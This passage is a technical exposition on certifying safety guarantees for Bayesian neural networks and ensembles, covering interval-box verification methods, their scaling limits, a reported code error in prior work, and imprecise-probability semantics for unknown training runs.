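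A modeller who cannot justify a single prior can keep several and report the range of results they give. In the sensor example, that range runs from 0.09% to 32%, which is too wide to justify approving the system. A few measurements with the sensor switched on would narrow the range far more than refining the prior would.

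## What can be guaranteed about many possible networks

A verifier for a single frozen network tries to prove that the network's output is safe for every input in some region. An engineer who has a posterior, an ensemble or only a training pipeline could mean several things by the same guarantee. Let T be the region of inputs, such as all slight variations on one image of a person beside the machine, and let S be the set of safe outputs. As before, f(w, x) is the output of a network with weights w on input x, and ρ(w) is the probability of those weights. W is the set of weights the engineer wants the guarantee to cover.

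| Guarantee | What it asserts | Object it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision robustness | For every x in T, the average of f(w, x) over ρ leads to a safe decision | Stochastic map |
| Probabilistic robustness | With at least a stated probability over w, f(w, x) is in S for every x in T | Distribution over maps |
| Universal safety | For every w in W and every x in T, f(w, x) is in S | Set of maps |

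In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) define decision robustness and probabilistic robustness. For a classifier, the decision is the class with the highest average probability. For a numerical prediction scored by squared error, the decision is the average output.

Decision robustness depends on the average at each input separately, so a kernel is enough to determine it. Probabilistic robustness cannot be determined from a kernel alone, because it requires the same network to be safe on all of T. Universal safety involves no probabilities.

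### Ten networks, one of them unsafe

Suppose ten equally likely networks each output the probability that a person is present, and an output counts as safe if it is above 0.5. Nine of them output 0.9 on every image in T. The tenth does the same except on one image, where it outputs 0.1. The average on that image is (9 × 0.9 + 0.1)/10 = 0.82, so the averaged predictor is safe everywhere in T. The share of networks that are safe everywhere in T is 0.9, so the claim that all of them are is false.

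If each of the ten networks instead fails on a different image, the average still passes at 0.82, but the share is zero. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, give the general relation:

Pr[f(w, x) is in S for every x in T] ≤ the lowest value over x in T of Pr[f(w, x) is in S].

Here the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.9.

A high share doesn't guarantee a safe average either. If nine networks output 0.54 and the tenth outputs 0, the share is again 0.9, but the average is 0.486, so the averaged predictor misses the person. Universal safety does imply decision robustness in this example, because an average of numbers above 0.5 is also above 0.5. The same holds whenever S is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members.

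The guarantee the engineer needs depends on what the developer installs. If the developer installs the average, running all ten networks on each image, the engineer needs decision robustness. If the developer draws one network at random and installs it, the engineer needs the share, which is the probability that the installed network is safe. This probability holds even if an attacker can inspect the network and pick the worst image in T, because the share counts only networks that are safe on every image.

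A share of 0.9 gives less assurance to a manufacturer that draws a new network every three months, because the chance that all twelve networks over three years are safe is 0.9¹², or 28%. If every network with weights in W is safe, then however many networks the manufacturer draws, all of them are safe as long as their weights are in W.

### Proving boxes of weights safe

The share is hard to compute because the safe weights form an irregular region in a space with thousands of dimensions. The method of Wicker and colleagues finds simple pieces of this region and adds up their probabilities:

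1. Draw weights from the posterior and put a box around them, by allowing each weight to vary up and down by a chosen multiple of its standard deviation.
2. Work out, layer by layer, an interval that contains the value of every unit for any input in T and any weights in the box.
3. If the resulting range of outputs lies inside S, keep the box. Every network in it is safe on all of T.
4. Repeat with more draws, then add up the posterior probability of the boxes kept, without counting any overlap twice.

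The total is a lower bound on the share. In step 2, the product of a weight and an input takes its smallest and largest values at the ends of their intervals, so only four combinations need to be checked.

A small network adapted from an example by Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, shows the calculation. It has two weights and computes

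f(x) = ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x)),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The posterior gives each weight an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. T contains all x from 0 to 1, and an output is safe if it is at most 1.

In the first box, both weights lie between −1 and 1. Then w₁ · x is between −1 and 1, the hidden unit is between 0 and 1, its product with w₂ is between −1 and 1, and the output is between 0 and 1, so the box is safe. A normal variable is within one standard deviation of its mean with probability 0.683, so the box has probability 0.683², or 46.6%. The second box has w₁ between −3 and −1 and w₂ between −3 and 3. Here the hidden unit is always 0, so the output is too, and this box is also safe. Adding its 15.7% raises the bound to 62.3%. The true share is 94.8%, and more boxes would bring the bound closer to it.

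The method gets an upper bound by finding boxes in which every network is unsafe and subtracting their total probability from 1. For decision robustness, it keeps all the boxes, safe or not, and uses the worst output in each. Suppose some boxes contain 80% of the posterior and no network in them gives "person" a probability below 0.9. The average probability of "person" is then at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, even if the remaining networks all output 0.

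When the posterior is a finite list of sampled networks, as with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, each box can shrink to a single point. The calculation is then to check each network and count how many pass. The same method works for the members of a deep ensemble.

### Why the boxes have to be wide

Boxes work badly in high dimensions. Batten and colleagues point out that a box that covers each of k independent weights with probability p covers all of them with probability pᵏ. The range within three standard deviations of the mean contains 99.73% of a normal distribution, but with 1,000 weights, a box of that width contains only 0.9973¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 7%, of the posterior.

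Adding more boxes of the same size works poorly because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of weights. Widening the box is far more effective. At four standard deviations, the same 1,000-weight box holds 94% of the posterior. A network for handwritten digits with one hidden layer of 128 units has about 102,000 weights, and a box reaching 4.5 standard deviations would still hold half of its posterior. But a wider box also widens the intervals at every layer, until the output range no longer fits inside S.

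Batten and colleagues therefore start with a small box, check it, then repeatedly enlarge and recheck it, keeping the largest box that passes. A refined method stretches the box further in directions that look harmless according to the network's gradient, which indicates how the output responds to each weight. Given the same sampled weights and starting size, both methods always do at least as well as boxes of fixed size.

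The table gives the average share of the posterior that each method certified. The weight counts for the digit networks follow from their layer sizes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Network | Weights | Allowed change per pixel | Fixed boxes (%) | Growing boxes (%) | Growing boxes with gradient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one layer of 128 | 102,000 | 0.025 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| Digits, one layer of 512 | 407,000 | 0.025 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
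| Digits, two layers of 50 | 42,000 | 0.01 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| Digits, two layers of 256 | 269,000 | 0.001 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| Digits, two layers of 1,024 | 1.9 million | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Three Bayesian layers | 0 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 35.6 |

All three methods were allowed the same number of interval calculations, and computing the gradients added at most 3.3% to the running time. On one CIFAR-10 image, using the gradients raised the certified share from 36.5% to 97.8%.

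The CIFAR-10 row is sobering because an allowed change of 0 means that T contains only the original image, so the difficulty comes entirely from uncertainty about the weights. The digit networks with one layer, and those with two layers of 256 or more, also had very narrow posteriors, with standard deviations of around 0.00001, so each posterior was close to a single network. For a network with one layer of 256 units, the certified share was above 99.9% or below 0.1% for 89% of the correctly classified images. Its average of 51.2% therefore mostly reflects how many images the method could certify, not a roughly even split of the posterior on each image.

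### A counting mistake and some run times

Batten and colleagues also found that the code released with the 2020 paper overstated its results. The published formula correctly multiplies the probabilities of the intervals within each box and then adds up the boxes, but the code added first and then multiplied. For example, if two boxes for two weights have no interval in common and every interval has probability 0.3, the right total is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Adding first gives 0.6² = 0.36, which includes combinations that take one weight from each box and that nobody has checked.

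The figures in the 2023 paper are also doubtful. For a system of 40 networks that advise aircraft how to turn, Wicker and colleagues divided the possible situations into 1.8 million regions. They report that in 74% of these regions, more than 98% of the posterior is safe. They state that they used five boxes, each extending 2.5 standard deviations either way, for networks of about 5,000 weights. But five such boxes hold less than 10⁻²⁶ of a posterior with independent normal weights, so the reported shares cannot follow from the published formula with those settings. The same counting mistake might explain this, although Batten and colleagues describe it only in the 2020 code.

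Computing both bounds for one region of the aircraft problem took 0.54 seconds on average, and computing them for all the regions in parallel took 61 hours. Certifying a digit image took about 25 seconds on one processor core for a network with 128 hidden units. Certifying a colour image of a traffic sign took about 34 seconds for a convolutional network with 471,000 weights. The convolutional network needed a special form of training that makes certification easier. Its accuracy was 72%, compared with 98% with ordinary training, but Wicker and colleagues could certify nothing about the version with ordinary training.

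Drawing networks from the posterior and verifying them one by one takes less computation. If 299 independent draws all pass, the engineer can be 95% confident that at least 99% of the posterior is safe, by the same calculation as for seeds. The amount of computation depends on how hard each network is to verify, but the number of draws doesn't grow with the number of weights. Wicker and colleagues object that a bound with a chance of error may not be good enough where safety is critical. This objection is less persuasive because the posterior itself is open to doubt, since it usually comes from a convenient prior and an approximation. Removing a 5% chance of sampling error therefore seems a small gain from a method that is hard to apply to networks with two hidden layers.

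### Every share is relative to a posterior

The proof that a box is safe concerns only the function f(w, x), so it holds whatever anyone believes about the weights. The engineer needs the posterior only to calculate how much probability the box contains.

In the example with two weights, the box from −1 to 1 has probability 47% if the prior's standard deviation is 1, 91% if it is 0.5, and 15% if it is 2, although the box contains the same networks in each case. It would therefore be useful to publish the boxes along with the total, so that a reader with a different prior could calculate the share under that prior.

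None of these is the share of seeds that lead to a safe network. To find that share, the engineer has to train networks with randomly sampled seeds, or prove that training always ends with weights in a region that has passed the check.

Wicker and colleagues describe related work that alters the posterior by removing all probability from weights not proved safe. Every network drawn from the altered posterior is therefore safe. However, the altered posterior may predict less well, and the developer must draw the installed network from it for this guarantee to apply.

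### Universal safety and the size of the set

Each successful box gives a small universal guarantee, because it covers all the weights in the box, whatever their probabilities. This can be enough to approve a pipeline. If training in the two-weight example clips both weights to the range from −1 to 1 after every step, every seed produces a network in the safe box, so the engineer doesn't need a prior or a sample of seeds.

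However, the guarantee fails if weights can be as large as 1.1, because the output could then reach 1.21. This makes the universal claim false even if such a network is very unlikely.

W must therefore have limits, and a normal posterior doesn't provide any, since it gives some probability to weights of every size. Some possible weights produce a network that does the wrong thing on almost any input, such as one whose last layer reverses every answer. An engineer can limit W by clipping weights or by listing a finite number of trained networks. If the architecture itself guarantees the property, as it can for equivariance, W can contain all weights.

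Clipping is much less helpful in a large network. A hidden unit with 784 pixel inputs between 0 and 1, and weights between −0.1 and 0.1, can take any value from −78.4 to 78.4 before its ReLU. After another layer or two, the output range includes every answer, so the bound is true but vacuous.

Letting W cover every network in the broad reading of F* would not help either. F* typically includes networks that fail on scenes absent from the data, so the universal claim would be false for a T made up of such scenes, and a better verifier would not change that.

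### Why an unknown choice needs a name

Many systems combine chance that an engineer can measure with choices that have no justified probability. An imprecise probability describes such a system with a set of probability distributions over its outcomes. *Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) presents a small programming language with one command for each kind of uncertainty. "bernoulli" tosses a fair coin, and "knight", named after the economist Frank Knight, returns true or false with an unknown probability.

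Their main example is easy to adapt to the machine. A person approaches from the left or the right, each with probability 1/2. Somebody has installed a network that may or may not detect people, and the engineer can't assign a probability to whether it does. The machine then either stops, misses a person on the left, or misses a person on the right.

If one unknown bit decides whether the network works on both sides, there are two extreme cases. Either the machine always stops, or it misses on the left half the time and on the right half the time. If a separate unknown bit applies to each side, there are four:

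| Network detects | Stops | Misses on the left | Misses on the right | Possible with one shared bit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Left only | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | No |
| Right only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | No |
| Neither side | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes |

The full set also contains every mixture of its extreme cases. With one shared bit, misses on the left and on the right are always equally likely, but the engineer can no longer conclude this with two bits.

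The trouble is that ordinary rules for rearranging programs turn one case into the other. It is natural to want three such rules: independent steps can change places, a step whose result nobody uses can be added or dropped, and a step that begins both branches of an if-statement can move in front of it. Now start with the program that reads one unknown bit and then tosses the coin for left or right:

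1. Swap the two steps, so that the coin toss comes first.
2. Move the reading of the unknown bit into both branches, "left" and "right".
3. Call the result x in the left branch and y in the right one. This changes nothing, because each branch uses only its own variable.
4. Add an unused reading of y on the left and an unused reading of x on the right.
5. Move both readings back in front of the coin toss.

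The program now reads two separate bits. Every step was legitimate, so any semantics that satisfies all three rules must give the two programs the same meaning, even though they describe different sets of distributions.

Liell-Cock and Staton solve this by naming the unknown choices. The command becomes knight(a), where a identifies which unknown bit to read. In step 3 the variable can change from x to y, but both branches still read a. Two reads of a always agree, but a read of a and a read of b may differ. The derivation no longer produces two separate unknowns, and all three rules can be kept.

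### Keeping one network the same throughout a system

In mathematical terms, let A be the set of names in a program, 2^A the set of ways to make each name true or false, and X the set of outcomes. The program denotes a function

t: 2^A → P(X),

which gives a distribution over outcomes for each way the unknown choices could turn out. To recover the imprecise probability, average t over every possible distribution on 2^A and collect the results.

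The same form works for a trained network if a name stands for a whole set of weights instead of one bit. A system with one training run then denotes a function of w, and a system with two runs denotes a function of w₁ and w₂. Suppose two cameras record the same scene, and an alarm sounds if their networks disagree. If both networks use the same weight file without sampling noise, the probability of an alarm is 0 for every w. If the files come from separate runs, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. These cases use the earlier shared-weight and separate-weight formulas, but without a probability distribution over w.

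The rules for joining components keep unknowns separate unless the modeller says otherwise. Joining two components gives a system with both sets of names, relabelled if they clash, so writing the network component twice creates two unknown networks. To represent two cameras that use the same weight file, the program must read the weights once and pass copies of the result to both. Only the branches of an if-statement can read the same name separately.

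A modeller may rename an unknown or add one that nothing uses, because neither changes the set of distributions. The rules sensibly forbid merging two unknowns, since an engineer shouldn't be able to turn two training runs into one by rearranging a formula. In the example with left and right, forcing the two bits to be equal would remove the cases in which the network detects people on only one side.

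Liell-Cock and Staton prove two results about the names. The first compares their method with the standard one, which keeps a set of distributions for each input but doesn't record which unknown produced which member. For a combined system, their method gives a set that is always contained in the standard method's set and is sometimes smaller. The standard method loses information in much the same way as a kernel does when it drops the dependence between outputs. The second result shows that the names are needed, because any theory that treated more programs as equal would lose either the connection with sets of distributions or some of the rules for composition.

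This is probably the best formal argument for giving a training run its own identity in a diagram. So far it applies only to finite sets of outcomes, and Liell-Cock and Staton leave open how to treat loops that could make an unlimited number of unknown choices. A simulation that reuses one network for a fixed number of steps avoids the problem with loops because it reads the weights only once.

### Unknown choices as wires

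In a string diagram, each component is a box with wires for its inputs and outputs. Sarkis and Zanasi (2025), in *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning*, add grading wires, which enter a box from below and carry its unknown choices. These wires keep a network's inputs from other components separate from what is unknown about the network itself.

Their version of imprecise probability allows only values made of bits. The grade of a component is the number of unknown bits it uses, so the diagram identifies an unknown by its wire rather than by a label such as a. The modeller can reorder these wires or add unused ones but cannot join two into one, which has the same effect as the rules for names. For the two cameras with one weight file, a single group of grading wires supplies the weights, and an ordinary copying operation sends a copy to each camera's network.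 Two training runs need two groups of wires. Readers may find this difference easier to see in the diagram than by comparing names in a long program.

Sarkis and Zanasi give a complete list of equations for these diagrams. Two diagrams describe the same process exactly when the equations can transform one into the other, so software could in principle check each step of a proof that they match. They also show how to add conditioning, the operation that updates a model on an observation. Conditioning matters once someone has tested a network, because a test result from one camera is informative about the other only if the two cameras share weights.

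The notation makes it easier to reason about a network's identity, but it does not make the network smaller. A component with *a* unknown bits stands for a list of 2ᵃ tables of probabilities, one for each way to set the bits. The smallest digit network in Batten and colleagues' experiments has about 42,000 weights, or 1.35 million bits if each weight takes 32. Its list would be too long to write out, so a proof has to treat the network as a single box and rely on facts about f(w, x) obtained elsewhere, such as from an interval calculation.

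### Between one posterior and none

An engineer often knows something about the probabilities but cannot defend one posterior. Imprecise probability handles this by combining an unknown choice of distribution with a random draw from it. In the two-weight example, the standard deviation of the weights could be an unknown number between 0.5 and 2, with the weights drawn at random once it is fixed. The box from −1 to 1 is then guaranteed to contain only 15% of the probability, which is its share in the worst case, a standard deviation of 2. If the standard deviation had no upper limit, no share above zero could be guaranteed for this box.

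Other boxes are less sensitive to the posterior. If w₁ is negative, the hidden unit is 0 for every x in T, so the output is 0 whatever w₂ is. If w₁ is positive and w₂ is negative, the second ReLU makes the output 0. Every network with at least one negative weight is therefore safe, and these networks have probability 75% for any standard deviation. To rely on that figure, the engineer only has to justify assuming that the two weights are independent and that each is equally likely to be negative or positive.
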